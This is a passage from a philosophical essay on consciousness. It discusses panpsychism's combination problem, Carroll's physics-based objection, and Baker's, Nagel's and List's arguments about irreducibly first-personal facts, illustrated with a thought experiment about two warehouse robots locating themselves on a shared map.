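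Twelve thinkers do not seem to require a thirteenth. Similarly, it seems conceivable that all the particles in Ruth's brain have their experiences while Ruth has none. This is like the zombie argument, except that the basic facts include the experiences of particles. A panpsychist might compare Ruth to a heap of sand, which exists as soon as the grains are in place. But convention can settle how many grains make a heap, not whether somebody is in pain.

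Qualities pose a difficulty because physicists recognise only a few basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each is a kind of experience, every colour, smell and pain must be made from only a few basic kinds. The structure of experience also doesn't match that of the particles. Ruth's experience is unified, and parts of it are smooth, like her view of a blank wall, but Chalmers says one might expect so many separate particles to produce a jagged collection of tiny experiences.

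The problem also threatens premise 3 of the Russellian argument. If Ruth knows directly what her pain is in itself, and it consists of trillions of tiny experiences, she ought to be aware of them. A panpsychist can reply that introspection reveals only part of the nature of pain. But then a physicalist can say the same, and add that introspection leaves out the fact that pain is physical.

Chalmers argues that panpsychists cannot avoid the problem by saying that pain is the inner nature of a whole pattern of nerve activity and has no smaller experiences as parts. If the particles already determine what the brain does, a pain that is not built from their inner natures has nothing left to cause. If they do not determine it, the view is very hard to distinguish from interactionism.

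#### Attempts to solve it

In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Sam Coleman tries to do without small subjects, so that there are no little minds to combine into a big one. He defends "panqualityism", a form of panprotopsychism on which the world consists of qualities like those people experience, except that usually nobody experiences them. Coleman still has to explain how anyone comes to experience any of these qualities. If he says that this happens when the brain uses them in a certain way, his critics can imagine a brain that does so with nobody experiencing anything. Many people also find it hard to understand how there could be a pain that nobody feels.

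Other panpsychists accept strong emergence. On their view, a basic law brings a new subject into existence when particles with simple experiences form a working brain. They therefore don't have to build Ruth out of smaller subjects. But a dualist can propose a similar law without supposing that particles have experiences, so panpsychism loses much of its advantage over dualism.

Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that other theories face similar problems. Everyone has to explain, for example, how the sight of a lemon and its smell belong to one experience. She suggests that people do not yet know certain key facts about how experiences combine, so the failure to find a solution does not count especially against panpsychism. This is a fair point about unity and structure, but it is less convincing about subjects, because physicalists do not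 believe that Ruth is made of smaller subjects.

Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, blame the problem on assumptions that philosophers took from classical physics, where the states of the parts fix the state of the whole. But quantum mechanics allows a pair of electrons to have a definite total spin of zero although neither electron has a definite spin of its own. Larger systems can have an enormous number of states that the separate states of their parts don't determine. Gambini and Pullin think that a person's experience could belong to such a state, provided that the brain contains or interacts with a suitable quantum system whose delicate states survive long enough.

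Their proposal removes one reason for thinking that wholes cannot have new basic features. However, an entangled pair of electrons has a joint state but, as far as anyone knows, no joint point of view. Particles also readily become entangled with their surroundings, so such a theory has to explain why Ruth's experience does not extend beyond her brain.

### Carroll's objection

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) that physicists know enough about ordinary matter to make all these additions unpromising. He appeals to the "Core Theory", which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but it covers the particles and forces in the human body. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to about a hundred billion electron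 volts of energy, and the chemical reactions in a brain involve less than a hundred electron volts. If the theory's general framework is right, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion for brains to fall outside it.

Carroll then presents a dilemma. Either the proposed mental properties change how matter behaves or they do not.

If mental properties do affect how matter behaves, Carroll wants to see the new equations. In quantum mechanics, the probability of a measurement result *a* is |ψ<sub>a</sub>|², where ψ<sub>a</sub> is a number that the wave function assigns to that result. Anyone who proposes that the probability also depends on a mental quantity, M<sub>a</sub>, would have to specify what M<sub>a</sub> is, how it changes, and how the new rule fits existing experiments. Carroll gives the example of electrons that can be either happy or sad.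 Physicists have to count every possible state of an electron when they calculate how electrons scatter off one another, so these extra states would have shown up in the results. If all electrons are happy, the calculations stay the same, but then their happiness has no effect on how they behave.

Strong emergence would require an even greater change. In the Core Theory, what a field does at one point depends only on the fields at that point. An electron therefore follows the same equations in a brain as in a rock, and cannot respond to the complexity of the brain around it.

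Carroll thinks that if the mental properties do not change how matter behaves, they cannot explain what people care about. A zombie Carroll, physically identical to him but without consciousness, would write the same paper. Like Frankish, he takes this to show that introspection is unreliable, although introspection was the reason for proposing the extra properties.

#### The Russellian reply

Goff (2021), in *Putting Consciousness First*, replies that Carroll misunderstands panpsychism by treating experience as an extra property that accompanies charge. Goff holds that charge is a form of experience. On this view, the equations are unchanged, and they describe the behaviour of experience. Carroll had also objected that an electron's charge never changes, unlike a person's experience, but Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience is always the same.

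They continued the argument in a podcast debate and on their blogs. In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Goff reports that Carroll conceded that, if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies behaviour as hardware underlies what a computer does. Carroll still denied that the behaviour should be credited to consciousness, because different hardware can run the same program. Goff answered that this does not mean the hardware does nothing.

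Goff is right that a property cannot be causally idle if it is identical with charge. But Carroll's objection about explanation still stands. If some other inner nature had the same dispositions, Ruth would still have picked up the phone and told the doctor that it hurt, so nobody could learn from her behaviour which inner nature her brain has. Goff also needs to solve the combination problem, because even if the experiences of electrons move Ruth's hand, her pain moves it only if it is built from those experiences.

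Goff defends strong emergence separately. He says the Core Theory could be a complete account of what particles and fields contribute, while a brain as a whole contributes something more. Someone who used only the Core Theory would then make false predictions about where the particles in a brain will go. Carroll would call that a failure of the theory, and he seems right. The claim is at least testable, though Goff thinks neuroscientists know too little to rule it out, since each pixel of a functional MRI scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

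Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, starts from the universe as a whole instead of from particles. He proposes that the cosmos has mental properties and develops towards its own goals, which explain why nature is orderly. Like Goff, he argues that this requires no change to the known laws. Defenders of this view don't have to explain how small minds combine into large ones, but they do have to explain how separate people could exist if there is one cosmic mind.

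Carroll expects consciousness to be weakly emergent. He thinks that "Ruth is in pain" and a description of her particles are two ways of talking about the same situation. Clark (2021), in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, objects that having two ways of talking doesn't show how a feeling arises. He says chemists can explain in terms of molecules why food slides off a non-stick frying pan, but nobody has a similar account of why certain brain activity hurts. Carroll's argument is therefore much stronger against new forces in the brain than for physicalism about experience.

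### Whether these views are still naturalist

Chalmers calls his dualism "entirely naturalistic" because it posits only basic entities that obey simple laws, with no spirits or miracles. Clark is not a panpsychist, but he agrees that a theory could treat consciousness as part of nature without treating it as physical.

Lewtas argues that Russellian monism is not a kind of physicalism, and some of his reasons bear on naturalism too. Physicalists trust their inventory of what exists because scientists drew it up using methods that have worked well. A Russellian monist adds inner natures that no experiment could detect, and so cannot claim the same support. Clark likewise objects that nobody has observed any sign of experience in particles. The evidence so far links experience to complex processes in brains.

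Both answers are reasonable, because one concerns ontological naturalism and the other methodological naturalism. A property dualist or Russellian monist can accept that the natural world is all there is, as long as "natural" does not simply mean "physical". They would find it harder to accept that the sciences are the best guide to what that world contains. If premise 1 of the Russellian argument is true, physicists could finish their work without learning anything about the inner nature of matter, and people would have to rely on introspection and philosophical argument to study it.

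Panpsychists need not be naturalists, either. In *Minding Creation Response to Critics*, a theologian recommends that other Christian theologians take panpsychism seriously. Interactionism conflicts most directly with current physics, but in one way it is closer to scientific practice than Russellian monism is, because if experience changes what particles do, an experiment could in principle reveal it.

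## The ability to think of oneself in the first person

Chalmers wants to add experience to the basic features of the world, but he sees no need to add anything for self-consciousness, which he counts among the psychological states that "pose no deep metaphysical enigmas". Lynne Rudder Baker quotes this remark in *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, a paper she presented in 2006, and thinks he is too casual. She argues that the ability to think of oneself as "I" challenges naturalism in its own right. She published a book under the same title in 2013.

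### The shopper and the two gods

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what new belief made him stop and look in his own trolley. An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when.

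Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Descriptions have the same problem. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, forgetting that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. His belief about the bearded philosopher would then have been false, but his belief that he was making a mess would still have been true. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself and thought "He is making a mess", he would have pushed his trolley faster to catch the man.

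Perry's solution is to distinguish what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads each to check his own trolley, though each has a belief about a different person. A bystander can also believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every true proposition.

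Lewis argues that a god who knew which possible world he lived in could still wonder which of its two mountains he lived on. This is his reply to the objection that the gods have missed a proposition, since there may be another possible world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and they do not know which of these worlds is theirs.

Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who learned which one he was would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Beliefs about the world also fit this account, since someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Lewis also discusses a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed this of himself too, and was right. The two men live in the same world, so if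 they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong. According to Lewis, they both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

Lewis doesn't think his examples count against science. He compares impersonal knowledge to a portable map with no "you are here" dot. A walker can't find out from the map where she is, but the map doesn't misrepresent the countryside. Some philosophers think the missing dot corresponds to a further, first-personal fact about reality. Baker's argument starts from people's ability to mark their own place on the map.

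### Baker's argument

Baker distinguishes two stages of the first-person perspective. The rudimentary stage is a conscious subject's capacity to perceive and act on things from its own position. Human infants have it, and so do many animals, perhaps all mammals. A baby shows it by drawing back from a looming figure.

The robust stage is the capacity to conceive of oneself as oneself, without using a name, a description or a pointing word such as "that woman". This requires a self-concept, which Baker illustrates with the sentence "I wonder how I will die". The second "I" shows that the speaker thinks of herself as herself, and someone with amnesia could wonder the same thing without knowing her own name. A self-concept is useless without other concepts, such as dying or promising. Baker holds that people learn these by learning a language from others, since someone who invented a language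 alone could not distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. She therefore thinks only persons reach the robust stage.

Jacob Berger's review of the book, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective, by Lynne Rudder Baker* (2015), questions whether the boundary is so sharp. Some philosophers think there are forms of self-consciousness that need no concepts, and some animals apparently recognise themselves in mirrors. Baker replies that the mirror test sets too low a standard. Her main argument does not depend on where the boundary lies, because it needs only human beings to have the robust capacity:

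1. According to naturalism, nothing exists except the entities and properties that scientific theories invoke.
2. Scientific theories are wholly impersonal.
3. So naturalists must either reduce every apparently first-personal property to impersonal ones or eliminate it.
4. They cannot reduce the robust first-person perspective.
5. They cannot eliminate it.
6. So naturalism is false.

To support premise 4, Baker argues that first-person sentences are not interchangeable with third-person ones. She is thinking of herself as herself when she wishes that she were a film star, but she may not be when she wishes that Lynne Baker were a film star. She infers that a self-concept expresses a property that no impersonal term expresses. In the abstract of *Can subjectivity be naturalized?* (2013), she says that nobody can reduce or eliminate this property "without cognitive loss".

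For premise 5, she argues that an account of reality without the robust perspective would be incomplete, because people could not make promises, apply for jobs or write wills if they could not think of themselves as themselves. She would include tractors in the inventory of reality for a similar reason. A complete description of the world has to mention them, and nobody can reduce facts about their purpose to facts about steering wheels and tyres.

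Premise 5 is plausible, but the argument for premise 4 is weaker. Two expressions can refer to the same property even if people cannot substitute one for the other in their thoughts, as physicalists say of "pain" and the name of a brain state. Baker has to show that a naturalist cannot explain the difference between her two wishes by the different ways she represents herself.

### A robot with a map

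Two robots, Seven and Eight, carry boxes around a warehouse. Each has a copy of the same map, which shows the position and battery level of every robot. The map shows that Seven's battery is nearly flat, but this is not enough to send Seven to the charger, because Eight has the same information. The engineers therefore add a marker to each robot's map. Signals from the robot's own wheels and cameras move the marker, and the robot's motors use the marker to steer. Once Seven's software connects the entry for Seven with the marker, Seven drives to the charger and Eight keeps working.

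This arrangement reproduces Perry's distinction. Both robots could be in the state "low battery at the marker", but the marker stands for Seven in one and for Eight in the other. An engineer can explain this impersonally by describing what moves the marker and what it controls. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* defends a similar view of people, that self-representations differ from other mental representations in their psychological role rather than in what they represent.

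Joseph Levine thinks naturalists can account for Baker's cases with a model of the mind on which thinking consists of computations on inner representations. He makes this criticism in *Common Sense Metaphysics* (2020), a collection of essays in Baker's honour edited by Luis Oliveira and Kevin Corcoran.

Baker would say that the marker leaves out what matters, the ability to conceive of oneself as a subject of experience. A dog lacks this ability too, though it perceives its surroundings from where it stands. The robot lacks even the dog's rudimentary perspective, which requires consciousness. For the robust perspective, Seven would need thoughts like "I believe that I am at shelf twelve", in which a thinker attributes to herself a thought about herself. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Baker's Argument* reconstructs Baker's argument that machines cannot be agents because forming intentions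 requires an irreducible first-person perspective, which machines necessarily lack.

The engineers could give Seven something with this structure. Seven could store a record that the robot at the marker estimates its own position as shelf twelve, with a possible error of half a metre, and use the record to decide when to check its position. Baker could answer that Seven still has no language and no idea of what a promise is. This would show that Seven lacks a self-concept in her sense, but not that the missing abilities have no functional explanation. She could also point out that Seven feels nothing. That would be a reason to deny it a first-person perspective, but she would then be returning to the hard problem, and she meant to raise a different problem.

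Baker also replies more generally that explaining a mechanism does not replace what the mechanism makes possible. For example, nobody could replace questions about the 1985 world championship match between Kasparov and Karpov with questions about the physics of moving bits of wood. This is true, but a naturalist can explain how people think "I" without asking them to stop, and Premise 4 requires more than the usefulness of first-person talk.

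### The self as a model

Baker considered Thomas Metzinger's theory by far the most comprehensive naturalistic account of the first-person perspective that she knew. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argues that the brain builds a model of the world and a model of the system doing the modelling. This self-model includes a person's bodily sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts.

Much of the self-model is "transparent", meaning that a person can introspect what it represents but cannot notice that it is a model. G. E. Moore made a similar point about colour when he said that someone who tries to introspect a sensation of blue sees only the blue. Because people do not recognise the self-model as a model, they take themselves to be selves. Metzinger concludes that "no such things as selves exist in the world". Unlike the illusionists, he accepts that conscious experience exists, but denies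 that a self has it.

Other parts of the self-model are "opaque", meaning that a person can recognise them as representations. When someone thinks "I am hungry", she attends directly to the hunger. When she thinks "I believe that I am hungry", she also represents herself as having a thought. According to Metzinger, her brain does this by building an opaque representation of itself into the transparent self-model. Seven's record of its possible error is a crude version of this, since the record represents the robot's position on the map as an estimate.

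Baker objects that Metzinger makes "I" ambiguous. On his account, the first "I" in "I believe that I am in Austria" refers to the whole information-processing system and the second to the content of its self-model, but Baker means that all of her is in Austria. She also argues that nobody could coherently accept the theory, because a mental representation cannot accept anything. Her moral objection is that if no real subject suffers the pain when a soldier's limb is amputated on a battlefield, there would be no obligation to relieve it. Metzinger told her by email that subjects without selves can suffer, that their suffering is real, and that people should minimise it.

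These are good objections to the claim that "I" refers to the content of a model. Seven's marker stands for Seven, not for part of the map, and a naturalist can say that "I" refers to the whole human being who has the self-model. Baker herself suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Metzinger takes a person to be an information-processing system with such a model. On that reading, the system accepts the theory and the soldier is in pain. Metzinger would have to give up his claim that nobody has ever been a self, but he could keep most of his explanation of why people think of themselves as they do. Di Francesco, Marraffa and Paternoster, in *Real Selves?*, also want a robust theory of the subject that fits contemporary neuroscience.

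Baker also objects to Metzinger's third-person analysis of "I am certain that I exist". When she utters that sentence, she is talking about Lynne Baker, whereas the analysis describes anyone who utters it. Neither her statement nor the analysis entails the other, so the analysis does not give the sentence's meaning. She allows that an empirical theory might one day state exactly when people have such thoughts, but says that it could not replace them. Again, a naturalist does not need to replace first-person thoughts in order to explain them.

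### Whether acting requires "I"

Baker uses Perry's shopper as evidence that people have self-concepts, since the shopper's behaviour seems impossible to explain without one. Salje's *The Essential Non-Indexical* says the belief that indexical thoughts are essential was once orthodox but now meets growing resistance. Much of this resistance comes from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who accept that thinking "I am making a mess" made Perry stop, but deny that actions in general require thoughts of this kind.

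In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) discuss a man called François who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he thinks "I am about to be shot". They offer an alternative in which he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They think this could be a complete explanation.

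José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have all these beliefs and desires and still not move, because he might not believe that he is François. Ofra Magidor replies that many things, such as paralysis, can stop someone from acting on his beliefs, and that a complete explanation does not have to rule them all out.

A harder case involves Anais, who shares François's beliefs and his desire but runs for help. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of possible actions, and an intention leads to action when it matches something in the inventory. Of the two, only François can make François duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) reports two replies. Dilip Ninan points out that Anais can duck too, so the inventory does not explain why only François does. Stephan Torre imagines that Anais has a magical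 power to make François duck but does not know it. She presumably would not use it, which suggests that agents also need to know which actions are available to them.

Cappelen and Dever wanted only one possible case of action without "I"-thoughts, and they give several. They never claimed that human beings actually work this way. In one case, a chief executive is too distracted to keep track of where he is, so his assistants monitor his brain and carry out his wishes. Such cases show that someone can get what he wants without first-person thoughts if other people or a helpful god make the connection to his body, but they don't show what makes that connection in an ordinary person.

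Millikan makes a more realistic suggestion in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She thinks each of us has an "active self-name", a mental name for the person whose behaviour we know how to control directly. We may express it in speech as "I", but it refers to us as a name does, not because we are the ones using it. The engineers could likewise remove Seven's marker and connect the name "Seven" directly to its motors. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally intended.

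Millikan's proposal makes the dispute less important for Baker. Whether or not the mental symbol counts as an indexical, some representation must be connected to the right body, and an impersonal account can describe that connection, so Perry's shopper is poor evidence for an irreducible property. Baker's examples of promising and wondering how one will die are better evidence for a special capacity, because they involve more than getting the right body to move.

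### What naturalists have to deny

Many naturalists reject premise 3, the claim that naturalism allows only reduction or elimination. In 2006 Baker directed her argument at reductive naturalists and left open whether a non-reductive naturalist could accept irreducible first-person phenomena. By 2013 she thought that most non-reductive versions of naturalism also failed. She argued that cognitive scientists treat apparent first-person facts as useful evidence but do not include them in their account of what exists.

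Owen Flanagan disputes this in a review that shares the book's title, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* (2015). He says many cognitive scientists accept that experiences and first-person thoughts are real, evolved by natural selection, and affect what people do. His own view, which he calls "subjective realism", is that conscious states are brain states with both an objective and a subjective side. He thinks Baker defines naturalism in a way that rules this out. He also finds it odd that she treats perspective as less important to a chimpanzee's continued existence than to a person's.

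Baker calls her position "near-naturalism". She believes that a human body constitutes a person without being identical to that person, much as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. She thinks microphysical properties constitute the first-person perspective in the same way, but that the perspective is a new property with its own causal powers. She does not appeal to souls, and she thinks natural selection may have produced this perspective. Near-naturalists accept the laws of nature and leave open whether anything supernatural exists.

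Flanagan considers this a familiar kind of non-reductive naturalism. De Caro does too, in *Two Forms of Non-Reductive Naturalism*, where he classes it alongside Hilary Putnam's liberal naturalism. Levine goes further and argues that near-naturalism meets Baker's own definition of the naturalism she opposes. Baker could answer that constitution is not reduction, so her view still conflicts with premise 3. But if a property can depend on microphysical properties in this way and still belong entirely to the natural world, non-reductive naturalists have good reason to reject premise 3.

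Baker's remaining disagreement with naturalists is about whether the sciences are the best guide to what exists. She thinks the natural sciences cannot explain everything. Her example is an explanation of how winning the lottery changes people's lives, which would miss the point if it left out the winners' beliefs and desires. But Flanagan counts psychology and sociology as sciences, and researchers in those fields can ask lottery winners what they think and want.

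## Whether there are irreducibly first-personal facts

Baker's argument concerned an ability, and a naturalist can answer it by explaining how people acquire that ability. In 1965 Thomas Nagel argued that an impersonal description also leaves out a fact. He imagined describing the whole world without words such as "I", "here" and "now". The description would cover every physical object and every person, including Nagel and everything he thinks and feels. Nagel thought it would still omit "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

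The fact that Nagel considered missing from an impersonal description is that he is the subject of these experiences, that this body is his, and that this person is the centre of his world. He did not mean the information he gives a stranger when he introduces himself. The fact also differs from what Mary learns when she first sees a tomato, because Nagel's description already includes everyone's sensations. Someone who read it would know that Ruth's side hurts and that her neighbour is asleep. According to Nagel, it would still leave out the fact that Ruth expresses by saying "I am Ruth".

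Physicalists can object that Nagel's own rules guarantee this result. He bans the word "I" from the description, so it cannot contain the sentence "I am Thomas Nagel". But a history of France written in Chinese can cover every French king without containing the word "king". Nagel therefore has to show that the description leaves out a fact, and not just a sentence.

### List's argument

List develops Nagel's idea into an argument against physicalism:

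1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts are impersonal.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on impersonal facts.
4. So some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

List thinks that when Ruth says "I am in pain", she states a fact that holds from her standpoint but not from her neighbour's. "Ruth is in pain" states an impersonal fact, which holds from both standpoints. List's argument does not infer what is possible from what people can conceive, or what facts there are from what Mary could know. A physicalist who answered the zombie and Mary arguments by rejecting those inferences therefore needs a different answer to List's argument.

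Tim Crane and Robert Howell hold that some physical facts are not "book-learning" facts, because a person can learn them only by having a certain experience or occupying a certain position in the world. This view might seem to threaten premise 2, but Howell denies that he is talking about the kind of knowledge people express with "I" and "now". List adds that anyone who accepted first-personal physical facts would already have conceded much of the case against physicalism in its usual form.

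Lewis's example of the two gods supports premise 3, since all the impersonal facts leave open which god "I" am. List makes the point more precise with centred worlds. A centred world is a pair ⟨w, p⟩, where w is a world, described impersonally, and p is a perspective within it. If r is Ruth's perspective and n is her neighbour's, then ⟨w, r⟩ and ⟨w, n⟩ contain exactly the same impersonal facts. But "I am in pain" is true at ⟨w, r⟩ and false at ⟨w, n⟩, so the impersonal facts do not determine whether it is true. Premise 3 is hard to dispute once someone has accepted that there are first-personal facts, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1.

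The same reasoning counts against standard forms of dualism, since Chalmers's inventory of the world is as impersonal as the physicalist's and also leaves out "I am Ruth". Nagel saw that adding souls would not help, because if Ruth can wonder why this body is hers, she can wonder the same about an immaterial soul. List's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer dualism to physicalism, unlike the arguments about Mary and zombies.

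### Whether the difference is only in the words

The main reply to premise 1 is that facts are never first-personal, although people have first-personal ways of representing them. It draws on the American philosopher David Kaplan's theory of words such as "I" and "now". Kaplan distinguished the rule for using such a word from what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking, so when List says "I am in Munich", he says that List is in Munich. A colleague who tells him "You are in Munich" follows a different rule but says the same thing, as does someone in Paris who says "List is in Munich". A single fact makes all three statements true.

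The same reply applies to "I am in pain." If the doctor writes down that Ruth is in pain, he has recorded the same fact she reported, even though he cannot feel her pain. Her way of thinking about the fact still matters, because it leads her to hold her own side and pick up the phone, much as the marker on a robot's map sends the right robot to the charger. This also explains why Nagel feels something is missing. Reading about Thomas Nagel does not by itself make a reader think "That's me", but someone who does think it has not discovered a further fact about the world.

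Similar reasoning would yield irreducible facts about times and places. A complete record of the weather at every place and time might show rain in Munich at noon on the first of May, but it would not contain the sentence "It is raining here now". By Nagel's reasoning, it would therefore omit facts about which time is now and which place is here. Fine (2005), in *Tense and Reality*, asks whether reality itself is tensed, spatially centred or first-personal, or whether people merely describe an uncentred reality from a point of view.

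Some philosophers believe in tensed facts, although most physicists treat time as one more dimension with no special present. But hardly anyone believes in an irreducible fact that Munich is here. Conitzer (2020) quotes the philosopher Williams, who observed in 1951 that people who refuse to think of time as a dimension are often quite willing to take space literally. Anyone who accepts first-personal facts but rejects facts about "here" has to explain the difference.

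In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) accepts the parallel but argues that facts about "here" and "now" depend on a subject. If nobody occupies any standpoint in a world, no place in it is here. Once List occupies a standpoint, it is a fact that he is in Munich. This replaces three puzzling kinds of fact with one, but it will not persuade people who agree with Lewis that a map without a "you are here" dot omits nothing about the countryside.

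#### The world as I find it

Realists about first-personal facts answer that Kaplan's theory doesn't explain them. It explains why David Chalmers speaks truly when he says "I am David Chalmers", which Chalmers himself thinks is quite different from explaining the fact that he is David Chalmers. He accepts that this may not be an objective fact, but says "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation". Even so, he calls such facts "thin" compared with facts about what experiences are like, and thinks materialists could accept them with much less revision to their view. List disagrees with him about how the two kinds of fact are related, and suggests that consciousness may be a particularly rich case of indexicality.

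Giovanni Merlo, another realist, imagines writing a book called "The World As I Found It". He would be its main character, and he thinks that a book of the world that left out his special role would be incomplete.

These answers express the conviction that something is missing, but Kaplan's followers would expect people to have it even if nothing were missing. If Merlo's neighbour wrote a book with the same title, it would have a different main character, and the two books could still agree about every event. To defend premise 1, a realist has to say that both authors are right about who is at the centre of the world, and that this is more than a difference in how they tell the story.

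### Two people in one world

Suppose that Ruth is lying in a dark room while her doctor is in a brightly lit kitchen. Ruth can truly say "I see a dark room", and the doctor can truly say "I do not see a dark room". If each of them states a first-personal fact, and these facts hold absolutely, then reality contains both the fact that I see a dark room and the fact that I do not. These facts cannot both hold from any one standpoint. The impersonal facts that Ruth sees a dark room and that her doctor does not are compatible, so the conflict arises only for someone who also believes in first-personal facts.

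In *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, List (2023) uses this conflict to show that four attractive claims cannot all be true, although any three can. The claims are that every conscious subject has first-personal facts, that there is more than one conscious subject, that all the facts in a world fit together, and that there is only one world. DeBrota and List (2026) make a fifth assumption explicit, that facts hold absolutely and not just relative to something. List had previously treated this as part of what it means to believe in first-personal facts. DeBrota and List use "objectivism" to mean this assumption together with the last two of the four claims.

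Kit Fine had already found a conflict of this kind, first about time. If it is raining today and was dry yesterday, someone who believes in tensed facts has to fit "It is raining" and "It is not raining" into one reality without privileging either day. Fine traces the problem loosely to an argument J. M. E. McTaggart published in 1908. McTaggart wanted to prove that time is unreal. *Kit Fine on Tense and Reality* (2016) explains that Fine instead wanted to show that there are several alternatives to that conclusion. Fine then applied the same scheme to the first person.

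| Thesis in DeBrota and List | Meaning | Rough equivalent in Fine |
|---|---|---|
| First-personal realism | Reality includes some first-personal facts for each conscious subject | Realism |
| Non-solipsism | More than one conscious subject is real | Neutrality |
| Non-relationalism | Facts hold absolutely, not relative to something | Absolutism |
| Non-fragmentation | All the facts in any one world can hold together | Coherence |
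| One world | Reality consists of a single world | Assumed without a name |

A reviewer of List's article objected that people can believe in first-personal facts without thinking them irreducible, just as someone can believe that chairs are real and that facts about chairs reduce to facts about particles. If "I see a dark room" reduces to "Ruth sees a dark room", the conflict disappears. List replied that first-personal facts change from one standpoint to another while impersonal facts stay the same, so nobody who understands first-personal facts can think that they reduce to impersonal ones.

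This reply makes the inconsistency genuine, but it also makes first-personal realism a much bolder claim. Everyone can agree that experiences belong to someone and that Ruth's pain hurts Ruth, but this does not imply that reality contains a fact that changes between Ruth's standpoint and her doctor's. List accepts that the conflict gives people reason to reconsider how plausible each of the four claims is.

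### The ways out and what they cost

Most philosophers of mind avoid the conflict by denying that there are first-personal facts. Physicalists are committed to this denial, and so is Chalmers if he wants many subjects in one coherent world. List finds it less clear what Nagel and Baker should say, because both seem to accept irreducible first-personal facts and neither seems to want solipsism or a divided reality.

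List regards the denial of first-personal facts as a form of anti-realism about the subjective side of consciousness. But someone who denies them can still hold that Ruth is conscious, that her pain has a felt quality, and even that this quality is not physical. They reject only the idea that "I am in pain", when Ruth says it, states a different fact from "Ruth is in pain". Their view leaves the hard problem unsolved but creates no new difficulty for naturalism. People who want to keep first-personal facts must give up something else.

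#### One privileged subject

Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism. On his theory, egocentric presentism, only one person's experiences are "present", and Hare holds that he is that person. Other people still wince, complain and take painkillers, and he can say that they are in pain in a functional sense. But he compares his pain with another man's by saying "Mine is present and his is absent". He does not mean that each pain is present to its owner, which would be an impersonal fact about both men.

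Hare's view lets reality be a single coherent world in which facts hold absolutely. He admits that it has the strange consequence that for millions of years creatures were born and died without any present experiences, until he, a physically and psychologically unexceptional person, came into existence. He accepts that people can imagine how things would be from someone else's standpoint, but treats the worlds of other subjects as something like fictions. DeBrota and List quote Fine's remark that it seems "metaphysically preposterous" for one person's standpoint to be the standpoint of reality.

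Merlo defends a milder view on which his own standpoint is privileged, but only subjectively, so he does not claim that it is privileged from everyone's point of view. This sounds less arrogant, but it is hard to say what the privilege amounts to if everyone has it from their own point of view.

#### Facts relative to subjects

A realist could instead say that first-personal facts hold only relative to a subject. "I see a dark room" is true relative to Ruth and false relative to the doctor. This is no more contradictory than saying that carbon dioxide contains more oxygen atoms than carbon monoxide but fewer than carbon trioxide. DeBrota and List compare such a reality to a look-up table that shows which facts hold relative to which subject.

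They object that these relative facts are not really first-personal. It is true for everyone, including the doctor, that "I see a dark room" is true relative to Ruth. Someone could know every entry in the table without knowing which subject she was. Fine complains that the view needs a "metaphysical self" outside the world for facts to be relative to, which he finds "barely intelligible". A relationalist might avoid that difficulty by saying that facts are relative to ordinary human beings, who are part of the world. Her theory would then be sensible, but hard to tell apart from the view that Ruth and the doctor represent the same impersonal facts from different positions.

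#### A fragmented reality

Fragmentalists accept that the facts of different subjects conflict and conclude that reality does not form a coherent whole. In *On Fine's fragmentalism*, Lipman (2015) describes such a reality as made up of fragments, with facts in one fragment incompatible with facts in another. Ruth's facts form one coherent collection and the doctor's form another, but the two do not combine. Fine does not endorse first-personal realism, but thinks those who accept it should choose the fragmentalist version.

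In *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, Lipman (2023) defends the view that subjects are "metaphysical standpoints" and that some facts obtain only from certain standpoints. As List explains, Lipman is led to fragmentalism by the principle that whatever is the case from any subject's standpoint is the case. The truth of "From Ruth's standpoint, I see a dark room" then implies that I see a dark room, while the corresponding truth about the doctor implies that I do not. Lipman could avoid this result by applying the principle only to his own standpoint, but he would then be close to Hare's solipsism.

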